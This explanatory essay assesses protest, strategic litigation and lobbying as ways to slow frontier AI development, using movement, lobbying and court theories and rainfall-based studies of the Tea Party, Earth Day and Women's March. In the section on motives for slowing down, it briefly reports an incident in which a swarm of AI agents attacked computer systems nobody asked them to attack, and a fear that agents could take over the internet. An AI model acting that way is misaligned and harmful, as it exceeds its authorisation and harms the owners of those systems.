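# Protest, lawsuits and lobbying as ways to slow frontier AI

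## The three strategies and what slowing frontier AI means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX (Grok). In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), but no pause followed.

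The three main ways to push for slowing or pausing frontier AI are public protest, lawsuits, and lobbying lawmakers and officials. Whether any of them slows AI depends partly on what developers need to continue their work.

### What a developer needs

Companies improve their models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and money. To scale, a developer needs very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house and power them, investors or customers to pay, skilled staff, and legal permission. People outside the company can put pressure on it by making any of these harder to get or more expensive.

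Chips get the most attention from people who think about how to restrict AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say chips give governments a convenient way to control AI because large stocks are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, anyone can count them, and few firms make them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt. They also admit that this control could weaken, since better algorithms let a developer do the same work with fewer chips, and countries that now import chips could learn to make their own. Campaigners have no direct control over chips, so they have to persuade a government to act.

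The other needs are easier to target. A data centre needs land and electricity, so neighbours and county boards can obstruct it. Money is a weak spot for a company seeking investors, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Staff can leave or refuse certain work. Barnett and Scher think people have neglected this approach, and mention the former Soviet scientists whom outside incentives kept away from nuclear technology. Developers also need permission, which American companies have by default because the US Congress has so far not regulated AI, but a court or legislature could withdraw it.

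### Protest, strategic litigation and insider lobbying

Protest is public action meant to show opposition and make a target uncomfortable. In 2025 Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He had been to a small, brief demonstration and found it too easy to ignore. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that pressing a company takes "coming every day" and "actually being annoying". He targeted the company and asked nothing of the government, which sets the AI hunger strikers apart from most climate activists who have used the method.

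Strategic litigation means suing to change policy or an industry's conduct, not only to win relief for the plaintiff. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups rely on a California law against unfair competition and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. The groups say they were injured because they had to divert resources from other planned work, but their request goes well beyond remedying that injury. *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), the announcement by Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, puts stopping the development of advanced AI in its headline.

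Insider lobbying tries to change policy by working directly with lawmakers, officials and their staff, such as by briefing them and drafting bills. Most campaigning on AI safety has taken this form. Transformer reports that advocates working with and within European regulatory bodies championed requirements for developer transparency and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) that ended up in the EU's AI Act of 2024.

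Organisations mix these methods. Public Citizen sues, lobbies and collects signatures. PauseAI US, best known for its demonstrations, held a conference in Washington in 2026 where it trained volunteers to lobby, sent them to meetings in congressional offices, and rallied them in front of the Capitol. The volunteers asked for an international treaty to halt frontier AI or, as a fallback, a bipartisan bill on evaluating AI risks. If one of those offices later backs the bill, it will be hard to tell whether the meeting, the rally or something else was the reason. So a comparison of the three strategies is only loosely a comparison of the groups that use them.

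### From attention to a slowdown

Campaigns can succeed at several different things, and studies of them measure different things too. In rough order of distance from the goal, the outcomes are:

1. Attention: how much people report on the issue, search for it and talk about it.
2. Public opinion: what people tell pollsters about AI, or about the campaigners.
3. Votes: how citizens vote in elections, and how legislators vote on bills.
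4. A law, a court order or a company promise.
5. A slowdown: frontier AI advancing later or less fast than it would have done without the campaign.

Each of these steps can fail to lead to the next. Protests can draw hostile attention. When the British group Insulate Britain blocked major roads, it made home insulation a much bigger public issue but also made its own tactics unpopular. Many people can also sincerely support limits on AI without ever basing a vote on them. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 poll that found about 60% support for the six-month pause, and later polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all economically relevant work) until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

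Laws and orders can also be short-lived. Safety advocates counted President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as a success, but President Trump rescinded it. Transformer describes such insider successes as fragile and adds that the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act.

Events in September 2026 suggest that company promises to slow down are weak evidence of an actual slowdown. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Seventeen days later, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump at the White House and signed a safety accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project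 optimism and police yourselves."

The steps can also happen out of order, or not happen at all. The nonprofits suing in San Francisco need to convince a judge and can win even if the public opposes them, while a lobbyist may prefer that the public never hears about a bill.

The slowdown itself is the hardest outcome to measure, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the campaign. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer. Three years of campaigning may still have had an effect, since progress might have been even faster without it. Anyone who credits a campaign with a slowdown therefore has to say what they are comparing with.

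### One company, one country, the whole world

Suppose a campaign completely stops the leading company, while its nearest rival, four months behind, carries on as before. The rival then reaches each new level of capability four months after the leader would have. The frontier is delayed by four months, however long the leader stays stopped. Stopping a company that is not in the lead may not delay the frontier at all.

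That is the simplest case of rivals offsetting one laboratory's restraint. In practice, the delay could be shorter if the leader's engineers, customers and chip orders go to the rival, or longer if the rival was moving fast mainly because someone was ahead of it. In a June 2026 statement quoted by Dawn, Anthropic made much the same point about itself, saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint pause. The following month, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

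The obvious remedy is for the companies to slow down together, but antitrust law makes that difficult. Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down and cheated subscribers out of better products. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't mind if each company slows down on its own. Rivals can offset that kind of slowdown, however. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to permit some safety conversations, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

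A national law would bind all the companies in one country, but the same problem would then arise between countries. Barnett and Scher think the solution depends on the size of the American lead. If it is large, the United States could pause alone for a while and use the time to negotiate, and what it gave up by pausing would show other governments that it was serious. If the lead is small, China would have to pause at the same time. They think only a global halt would last for decades.

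Roussel and colleagues use game theory to model the international case as two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys. Pausing removes the risk but means giving up capability. A catastrophe harms both states, and they measure that harm as a multiple of the value of winning safely. If both governments think the harm would be great enough, each pauses out of self-interest, whatever the other does. If they think it would be smaller and their capabilities are nearly equal, both race. Under some conditions, each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same.

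The fourth possibility, which the paper calls Subversion, is another case of the offsetting problem. The frontrunner pauses because it expects to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. The model shows that a pause can be rational for selfish states, which many critics of pausing deny. But it takes governments' beliefs as an input, so it can't establish that real governments hold the beliefs that would make a pause rational. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

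### Pauses, moratoriums and safety rules

Campaigners also differ in what they want. A conditional pause stops development when an agreed trigger occurs and lets it resume when agreed conditions hold. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause development, and said that the laboratories would first have to settle what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would oversee it. A moratorium bans development until someone shows that it is safe to continue. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement asks for a moratorium on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Barnett and Scher envision a moratorium that might last decades.

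The main difference between a conditional pause and a moratorium is that a conditional pause lets work continue until there is evidence of danger, while a moratorium stops it until there is evidence of safety. Despite its name, PauseAI US asks for something closer to a moratorium.

Safety rules set requirements for developers without limiting their pace, so they slow development only as a side effect, when an audit takes time or a model fails a test. The White House accord is similar but weaker, because its signatories' commitments to internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight are not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Amodei's "pacing" lies somewhere in between. He wrote in September that it does not mean halting training, but in November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement,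 the point at which AI systems design their own successors without people (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

A campaign that demands a moratorium and gets an audit requirement has changed the law, but whether it has slowed frontier AI depends on how long the audits take and whether a company would have delayed its model anyway.

### Why people want a slowdown, and why others oppose it

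The main argument for slowing down is that AI companies are improving their models faster than anyone is learning to control them. Barnett and Scher think the present course will probably end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction, through loss of control of AI systems, misuse by terrorists or others, or war between great powers over AI. They also fear that AI could entrench a tyranny. Amodei has a more immediate worry, citing AI's growing part in building its own successors and a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two spent on research into making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger. Others care most about who decides how fast AI advances. OpenAI itself said in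 a June report, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that no single company should set the pace, and Karpf doubts that an industry racing for market share can police itself.

Opponents reply that delay also harms people, since AI may help to cure diseases and make people richer, and each year of waiting postpones those benefits. Many also expect China to gain ground during a delay. President Trump favours rapid development on these grounds, and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has argued that an American moratorium would strengthen bureaucracies and give China an enormous advantage. Amodei talks of pacing development but still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Some people fear the enforcement more than the technology, because a body able to stop AI everywhere would hold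 a great deal of power. Others don't believe in the danger. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that systems based on language models will never rival human intelligence, as To Vima reports, and has compared their intelligence to a cat's. Some sceptics quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* regard the companies' warnings about self-improving AI as hype, and such warnings can look like a business strategy when the companies keep racing.

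## What theories of movements, lobbying and courts predict

Most theories of political pressure come from American cases such as civil rights campaigns, pension clubs, farm bills and nuclear power. They weren't developed for an industry of a few companies whose products change every few months. They are still useful because each describes a mechanism by which pressure works, and a campaign will probably fail where that mechanism is missing.

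### Protest

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978) and later books that people in any one time and place protest in only a few ways. French villagers of the eighteenth century seized grain, while workers a century later marched and went on strike. Tilly called the methods a group knows its repertoire. People learn these methods from earlier struggles, and a familiar method has an advantage because participants know what to do and onlookers know what it means. The theory therefore predicts that new movements will borrow old methods, even when a new one would hurt the target more. It would be wrong if movements regularly invented methods to suit new targets. AI campaigners have fit the theory so far by marching, rallying and going on hunger strike, though none of these affects a developer's supply of chips or electricity.

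In *Tactical Innovation and the Pace of Insurgency* (1983), the sociologist Doug McAdam used New York Times reports to track Black protest in the United States from 1955. Protest increased after each new tactic, such as the sit-in or the freedom ride, and fell as opponents learned to counter it. In Albany, Georgia, for example, the police chief arrested demonstrators without public violence, which denied them the confrontation they needed. So a weekly march outside an AI company's office should bother the company less in the tenth week than in the first, unless the crowd grows. But McAdam measured how much protest took place, which is only loosely related to how much it won.

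Timing also matters. Peter Eisinger, a political scientist who compared protest across American cities in 1973, found most of it where local government was partly open to outsiders. People have little reason to protest if they expect to get nowhere or already have easy access to government. Later writers on political opportunity added other openings, such as splits among the powerful and allies in high office, and predicted that the same protest would achieve more when such an opening exists. Because anyone can find an opening after a movement has won, a fair test of this prediction requires identifying the opening beforehand.

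Edwin Amenta and his colleagues proposed a more specific theory, political mediation, after studying the Townsend Plan, a 1930s movement that demanded $200 a month for Americans over 60. They argued that protest changes policy through officials, who respond when doing so helps them keep office or pursue their own aims. A show of numbers may be enough to move sympathetic officials, but if officials are hostile, the movement has to threaten something they value, usually their seats. A large rally should therefore have little effect on a hostile legislator whose seat is safe, and evidence that such rallies often work would count against the theory. AI campaigners will find it hard to threaten hostile officials' seats as long as most people who tell pollsters they want limits on AI vote on other issues.

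Protests against businesses can lead government officials to act. Andrews and Gaby (2015), in *Local Protest and Federal Policy*, examined how President Kennedy came to pursue major civil rights legislation in 1963. Most protesters targeted local businesses such as restaurants, cinemas and hotels, but they also influenced federal policy. A protest outside an AI laboratory could likewise have its effect mainly by leading an official to act to end the disruption. A radical flank may also make moderate campaigners look reasonable to officials, or discredit them by association.

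### Lobbying

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) begins with evidence against the popular view that lobbyists persuade undecided legislators or buy their votes. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, and campaign donors mostly give to legislators who agree with them too. The sums are also oddly small for bribes, with one study the paper discusses putting the price of a vote on the 1985 farm bill at an extra $180 in contributions. Legislators also regularly invite advice from public interest groups that have no money to donate and few members to mobilise.

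In one theory, lobbying works as a subsidy to legislators who are already allies. A member of Congress cares about many issues but lacks the time and staff to pursue them all. A lobbyist specialises in a few, and can supply research, speeches, draft amendments and counts of likely votes. This help lets an ally do more of what she already wanted to do, so the lobbyist doesn't have to persuade her.

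A hypothetical example shows why a lobbyist's strongest allies make the best targets. Suppose two congressional offices each have 100 hours of staff time a week, and the first spends 10 of them on AI while the second spends 60. A lobbyist gives each office five hours of finished work on AI, and both keep dividing their total time in the same proportions. The first office now does 10.5 hours of work on AI, a gain of only half an hour, because its staff move the other 4.5 hours to other issues. The second does 63 hours, a gain of three. The lobbyist can reduce this shift by tying help to the office's own effort, for example by offering to develop an amendment alongside the staff who will promote it. If the lobbyist matches each hour the staff put in, even the first office gets 20 hours of work from its usual 10. Hall and Deardorff think most real lobbying resembles this matching arrangement.

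The theory predicts that lobbyists will leave opponents alone, seldom approach the uncommitted, and concentrate on allies who can get things done, such as committee chairs. Their help should change few votes but make allies work harder. If briefings often made indifferent or hostile members start working on an issue, that would be evidence against the theory. Hall and Deardorff do expect persuasion when a legislator has only a weak view, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, but they think these conditions seldom coincide.

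Insider lobbying to slow AI therefore depends on already having an ally in the legislature. Lobbyists for a moratorium that hardly any legislator supports have hardly anyone to subsidise, while a bill on evaluating AI risks may already have a sponsor who is short of staff. AI companies can subsidise their own allies, and Hall and Deardorff accept that the system favours whoever can pay for more research and lobbyists. They also warn that researchers who measure influence only by the votes of the legislators lobbied will underestimate it, because an ally may use a lobbyist's information to win over colleagues.

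Lobbying continues after a law passes, when agencies act on their powers. Hall and Miler (2008) extend the subsidy theory to this period. Legislators rarely have the time or incentive to challenge an agency, so lobbyists help sympathetic legislators do it. An AI company that lost in Congress could use this route to weaken the rules that followed. The subsidy theory has not replaced its rivals, however. Serlin and You (2026) note that most accounts of trade lobbying either assume that interest groups and politicians exchange favours or don't specify how lobbying works.

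Ken Kollman's *Outside Lobbying* (1998) studies groups that try to influence legislators by asking citizens to write, call or visit. Such a campaign signals to legislators that their constituents care about an issue, and it also makes more constituents care. The signal is informative because it takes effort to send. A group with little support will struggle to fill a hundred offices with volunteers, whereas almost any group can generate form letters. Outside lobbying should therefore help most when a cause has more support than legislators realise, and help little when support is thin. Evidence that legislators respond just as much to thin support would count against Kollman's theory.

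Hall and Deardorff add that the effect depends on who receives the signal. They imagine parents who learn that air pollution harms asthmatic children and start pressing for cleaner air. A legislator who already agrees with the parents will work harder, while one who strongly disagrees will probably vote as before but do less, so that voters have less to blame her for. Only a legislator near the middle is likely to switch her vote. Campaigners may therefore succeed by getting an opponent to do less, which voting records would not show.

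### Courts

Gerald Rosenberg, a political scientist and lawyer, argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts can seldom produce major social change by themselves. Judges have to base their rulings on existing law, hesitate to defy the other branches of government, and depend on other people to carry out their orders. Rosenberg's best-known evidence concerns *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racially segregated schools. Almost ten years later, only about 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. The share rose above 90% in the early 1970s, after Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and federal officials could withhold money from segregated schools. Rosenberg also looked for indirect effects, such as more press coverage of civil rights after *Brown*, and found little sign of them. He worried that litigation draws money and talent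 away from politics.

He did allow that a ruling can matter when it has precedent and a good deal of political support behind it, and when something makes people comply, such as a penalty, a subsidy or a business opportunity. The theory would be wrong if court orders often transformed an industry while legislators, officials and the public were all hostile.

Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994) is the main reply. McCann studied the American campaign for pay equity, or equal pay for different jobs of equal value, such as secretarial work and jobs held mostly by men. By the mid-1980s federal judges had largely rejected the legal theory behind the campaign, but McCann found that the lawsuits had still helped the movement. They drew publicity, led many women to see their low pay as an injustice, helped unions recruit, and gave employers a reason to bargain. In Washington State, a public employees'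 union won its case in 1983, lost on appeal in 1985, and still got a settlement that raised pay.

Rosenberg and McCann disagree partly because Rosenberg looks for changed conditions in schools and workplaces, while McCann also counts new members, stronger organisation and people's sense of their rights. McCann relied heavily on activists' accounts, and activists may overrate a lawsuit they worked on for years. The unions he studied could also use publicity to win higher pay because they were already bargaining with the employer. McCann would be wrong if losing a suit usually left a movement no larger and no better placed to bargain.

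Frontier AI is an easier case than school segregation in one way, because the nonprofits' suit in San Francisco names only five companies, while *Brown* needed the cooperation of school boards across the South. Rosenberg's political obstacle remains, since the suit relies on a California statute that Congress could override. The benefits McCann describes arrive slowly, because a movement that grows out of a lost case doesn't delay AI until it wins something else. That is a drawback when the technology may look very different in two years.

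### Choosing the venue

Courts, legislatures and county boards can all make decisions that affect AI companies, so campaigners have to choose among them. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made that choice central to their theory of how powerful industries lose. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, outlines the theory and covers eight issues, including smoking, pesticides and nuclear power. Within two decades, nuclear power went from being known for cheap electricity to being seen as dangerous.

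They argue that an industry does well when a small circle of specialists, agencies and committees makes the decisions about it, an arrangement they call a policy monopoly. A favourable policy image, a mixture of facts and emotion that the public can easily grasp, protects this monopoly. If critics attach a worse image to the industry, politicians who had left the subject to specialists feel entitled to step in, and most of these newcomers want change. Each intervention attracts more attention, which leads to more interventions. They therefore expect policy to stay nearly still for long periods and then change abruptly. Small, steady changes unrelated to the industry's image or to which institutions make the decisions would count against the theory.

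Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, give American crime policy as an example. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings about crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. They can't tell which of the three was the main cause. They also say that an issue must be on the agenda for a major change to happen, but that being there doesn't guarantee one. The theory is much better at explaining why a policy change was large than at predicting when it would happen. It doesn't predict the direction of change either, since waves of enthusiasm can build policy monopolies and waves of criticism can destroy them. If Americans come to see AI chiefly as a race with China, more attention to it could speed up its development.

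Campaigners who lose in one venue can try another, a practice called venue shopping, but they switch less easily than the term suggests. *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (Pralle 2003), a study of Canadian forest campaigners, found that groups often choose a venue by experiment, or because it suits their identity and their organisation's needs. They may also move because they have come to understand the problem differently. For example, a group that sees itself as a grassroots movement may dislike suing even when a lawsuit would work, and a group staffed by lawyers may sue out of habit. Groups also have limited expertise, and the skills needed to challenge a county's water permit are of little use in lobbying a Senate office.

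Groups can learn to change venues, though. In the 1990s, clean-air campaigners in Idaho and neighbouring Washington State tried to restrict the burning of grass-seed fields. Ley and Weber (2015) interviewed 35 people involved for *The Adaptive Venue Shopping Framework*. The Idaho group, which had only 400 members by 2002, chose the federal courts. Most of the state's population lived far to the south, and about 50 farming operations were paying into a well-organised association. The Washington campaigners tried collaboration first, then succeeded through local and state bodies. Ley and Weber conclude that groups weigh their own resources, their opponents' resources and how far opponents control each venue, and that they try another venue after a failure. Pralle's account implies that more groups would stay in the same venue. Two neighbouring cases are too few to show which is more common.

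*Shopping in the political arena*, a survey-based study of charter school advocates in three American states, found that advocates with fewer resources targeted fewer venues. Most were also drawn to any venue already working on the issue. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it may crowd advocates into the same venues.

Campaigners' opponents also shop for venues, and *The "Mouse That Roared"* (Pralle, 2006) uses the Canadian pesticide campaign to show that this can backfire. When Canadian towns began restricting lawn pesticides, two lawn-care companies challenged the bylaw of Hudson, Quebec, in court. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the bylaw in 2001, which strengthened the legal basis for other towns' bylaws. Opponents have already turned to the courts in the AI dispute, where chatbot subscribers sued over an alleged agreement to slow down. A win for campaigners in one venue is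 therefore provisional as long as their opponents have other venues to try.

### When a company gives in

The theories so far mostly explain how governments respond, but a model by Joseph Luders, a political scientist who studied the civil rights movement, also covers companies. In this model, a target compares what it would lose by agreeing (its concession cost) with what it would lose if it refused and the campaign continued (its disruption cost). It gives in when the disruption cost is higher. *Local Struggles* (Luders 2012) applies the model to local civil rights campaigns and includes how targets expect third parties to react. For example, a shop might expect white segregationists to punish it for integrating.

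This model doesn't require persuading anyone. Sidney Smyer, a property magnate in Birmingham, Alabama, led the local business elite's push for integration during the 1963 boycott. ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons* recounts that he described himself that May as "still a segregationist". In an article on the 1964 Civil Rights Act, the historian Kevin Young argues that the civil rights movement won because it directly hurt white business owners (Young, 2024). King (2011) gives a reason to expect disruption to work especially well on companies: a few senior managers make the decisions, so outsiders have fewer ways to take part than they do in government.

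To illustrate the model, suppose critics want an AI company to postpone training its next system by six months. The figures are invented. The delay would cost $100 million a month, so the concession cost is $600 million: $400 million from losing customers to rivals and $200 million from idle staff and equipment. The company faces a march, a lawsuit seeking an injunction (a court order to stop training), and neighbours who are blocking the site of a new data centre.

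| Pressure | Where the cost comes from | Disruption cost (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| March | Security, lost working time, bad publicity | $5 million |
| Lawsuit | $30 million in legal fees, plus a 10% chance of a year-long ban costing $1.2 billion | $150 million |
| Blocked site | Twelve months' delay at $40 million a month | $480 million |
| All three | | $635 million |

No single campaign would cost the company enough to make it give in, but together they would cost it more than $600 million, so it should. This assumes that the campaigners all make the same demand and all stop once they get it. If the neighbours would keep blocking the site anyway, agreeing to the delay would save the company only $155 million, and it should refuse. The costs may also overlap, since a company has less use for a new data centre if a judge has banned its training.

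Protest mainly raises the disruption cost, and a single march raises it very little. A lawsuit raises it because the company might lose. In this example, the suit alone would justify a six-month delay only if the company put the chance of an injunction above 47.5%. At 10%, it might still settle for a delay of up to six weeks. Once a judge has granted the injunction, the company must instead choose between obeying it and paying the penalties for contempt of court.

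Lobbying can lower the concession cost. If a law made every rival wait the same six months, the company would keep its customers and its concession cost would fall to $200 million. The blocked site alone would then be enough to make the company concede. A law with heavy fines would also raise the disruption cost.

However, the neighbours may not care when the company trains its model. If they only want the data centre somewhere else, and moving it costs $200 million, the company should move it rather than lose $480 million. The neighbours would get what they wanted, but their campaign may barely delay frontier AI.

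The model is weakest where costs are hard to quantify, as with reputation, staff morale and competition. A company that gives in may look responsible to customers, or it may look like an easy target and attract more campaigns. Some engineers might resign if their employer ignored a safety protest, while others might leave if it stopped building. Competition is the hardest to account for because the concession cost depends on what rivals do next, and executives who believe that the first company to build a far more capable model will take the whole market may consider almost any delay unacceptable. The model also risks circular reasoning, because a researcher who sees a company give in can always conclude that its disruption cost must have been higher than its concession cost. A real test needs estimates of both costs before the company decides.

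### Conditions for success

The table applies these theories to frontier AI. The conditions it lists are predictions, and several are about changes in policy or company conduct that might not slow AI development.

| Strategy | Should succeed when | Should fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Protest against a company | Costs keep rising, the demand is cheap to meet, and protesters will stop once they get it | The company has learned to cope, or expects rivals to take its customers |
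| Protest aimed at officials | Officials sympathise already, or protesters can threaten their seats | Officials are hostile and electorally safe |
| Lawsuit seeking an order | Precedent and political support exist, and few parties have to comply | Legislators can override the ruling and want to |
| Lawsuit meant to build a movement | An organisation is ready to recruit and bargain while the case runs | Supporters have no way to use the publicity |
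| Insider lobbying | Capable allies in office lack time or expertise | The proposal has no committed supporters in the legislature |
| Outside lobbying | Constituents care more than their legislator realises | Support is thin, or contacting the legislator costs people almost nothing |
| Moving to a new venue | The venue is open to the campaign's image of AI, and the group has the right skills | Opponents dominate the venue, or can reverse the decision in another |

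## Natural experiments on protest and votes

Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, use a river clean-up in Albion, Michigan, to illustrate how hard it is to tell what activism achieves. On 22 April 1970, the first Earth Day, residents cleaned up a section of the Kalamazoo River. The city made a park there and opened a recycling centre, and Walt Pomeroy, the student who led the clean-up, went on to a career in environmental campaigning. But the city had asked for the clean-up because it already wanted a park, and Pomeroy might have had the same career without Earth Day.

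Most evidence on protest is hard to interpret because people tend to protest where many of their neighbours already agree with them, and those places might have changed in the same direction anyway. The bias can also run the other way if people protest most where they are losing. Researchers can compare places with similar incomes, populations and past election results, but they can't observe everything that makes a place likely to change. Nobody has run a true experiment, which would assign protests to towns at random, and the closest substitute so far relies on differences in the weather.

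### The rainfall method

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a protest that organisers planned for many places on a date fixed in advance, and look up how much rain fell in each. Compare places with a similar usual chance of rain, to avoid setting Seattle against Phoenix. The differences that remain are mostly luck.
2. Check that rain reduced attendance.
3. Compare later outcomes, such as election results, in the rainy and dry places. Dividing the difference in votes by the difference in attendance gives the number of votes per extra protester.
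4. Repeat the comparison with rain on dates when nobody protested. These are placebo tests. If rain on an ordinary April day predicts the election about as well, the protest probably isn't the explanation.

The division in the third step is valid only if rain affects votes solely by changing how many people protest. But rain may also spoil the mood of those who turn up, or keep reporters away. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, counts 194 ways studies that use weather might break this rule, and calculates that other effects of a plausible size would often overturn published results. Studies of one-day protests are less exposed to this problem than most, because one wet afternoon is unlikely to change a county's economy or health a year later.

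Rain also falls on whole regions at once. A storm over Ohio soaks dozens of neighbouring counties that tend to vote alike, so the state's 88 counties are closer to one independent observation than to 88. Researchers who treat each county as independent will be too sure of their results.

### The Tea Party rallies of 2009

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies in 542 counties. The researchers compared 2,758 counties, including those without a rally, and called a county rainy if at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day. The 588 rainy counties had voted much like the dry ones in 2006 and 2008.

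On average, about 0.16% of a county's population attended a rally, and rain cut that by 0.082 percentage points, or about half. Rainy counties then cast fewer Republican votes in the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, by 1.04% of their population. (The election year matters because Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, a review of these studies, gives it as 2012.) Dividing one difference by the other gives the votes per protester:

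1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7

Madestam and colleagues estimate that each extra person at a rally in April 2009 led to 12.59 extra Republican votes about 18 months later.

The researchers also found changes that could explain how one person might have such a large effect. Counties where the rallies stayed dry had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers in 2010, and roughly twice the attendance at the following year's rallies. People in dry districts were about 6 percentage points more likely to support the movement strongly, compared with an average of 12%. The researchers think that people met at the rallies and then kept organising. Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies seem to have brought out extra Republican voters more than they converted Democrats.

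Members of Congress from dry districts also cast about one more conservative vote in 2010, out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union scored. Democratic members from these districts were about 9 percentage points more likely to retire. This matches the prediction of political mediation theory that hostile officials will respond when a movement threatens their seats.

Two checks suggest that these results are not a fluke. Rain on the day of the 2009 rallies did not predict how counties had voted in 2008. The researchers also ran the analysis on 627 placebo dates, all of them April days between 1980 and 2008 with rain in at least a tenth of counties. For attendance, only 0.4% of those dates gave a more negative estimate than the actual rally date. For the Republican share of the vote, 3.7% gave a more negative estimate and 9.1% gave a larger one in either direction, so the result meets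 the usual 5% standard in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided test. When the researchers combined all their outcomes, no placebo date gave a more negative estimate and 2.9% gave a larger one in either direction, which meets the standard in both tests.

### Earth Day and the long run

The first Earth Day, in 1970, was much bigger, with 20 to 25 million participants, or about one American in ten. It was also less partisan, and many of its events were lessons, litter collections and tree plantings. Hungerman and Moorthy used national survey answers from 1977 to 1993 to compare people in places that had been rainy on that day with people in places that had been dry. Those in the rainy places were less supportive of environmental spending, mainly if they had been under 20 in 1970. In that group, one standard deviation more rain (a standard deviation is a typical departure from the average)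 went with 0.08 standard deviations more opposition.

Rainy places also had 0.086 standard deviations more carbon monoxide in the air over the next 20 years, and 0.13 standard deviations more births with congenital abnormalities. Rain on other days that April generally had no effect. Hungerman told the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that the size and persistence of the results surprised him.

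The infant health results are surprising. The proposed explanation is that rain weakened local environmentalism, which left the air dirtier, which harmed babies. Effects normally shrink at each step of such a chain, but here the largest comes at the end. This is a reason for caution more than a refutation, because standard deviations of different things are not strictly comparable. The evidence for dirtier air is also thin. Dickens notes that carbon monoxide was the only one of five pollutants with a clear effect, and suspects a false positive. The survey results are more useful for judging protest, because they depend on fewer steps and suggest that a single day can shape young people's attitudes for a decade or more.

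### The Women's March and Black Lives Matter

About three million people joined the Women's March in January 2017, the day after President Trump took office. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, first tried the Tea Party method, but it failed because rain did not predict attendance. They then had a computer search many measures of the day's weather for the ones that best predicted attendance. This makes the method less convincing, since a search through enough measures will find some that fit by chance. They found that larger marches raised voter turnout in the 2018 House election and increased the vote shares of women and of candidates from ethnic minorities.

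The effect was about three votes per protester, a quarter of the Tea Party figure. Dickens also found a small discrepancy in the paper's main result, the increase in these candidates' vote share from an extra 1% of the population marching. It is 12.95 percentage points in the text and 12.70 in a table.

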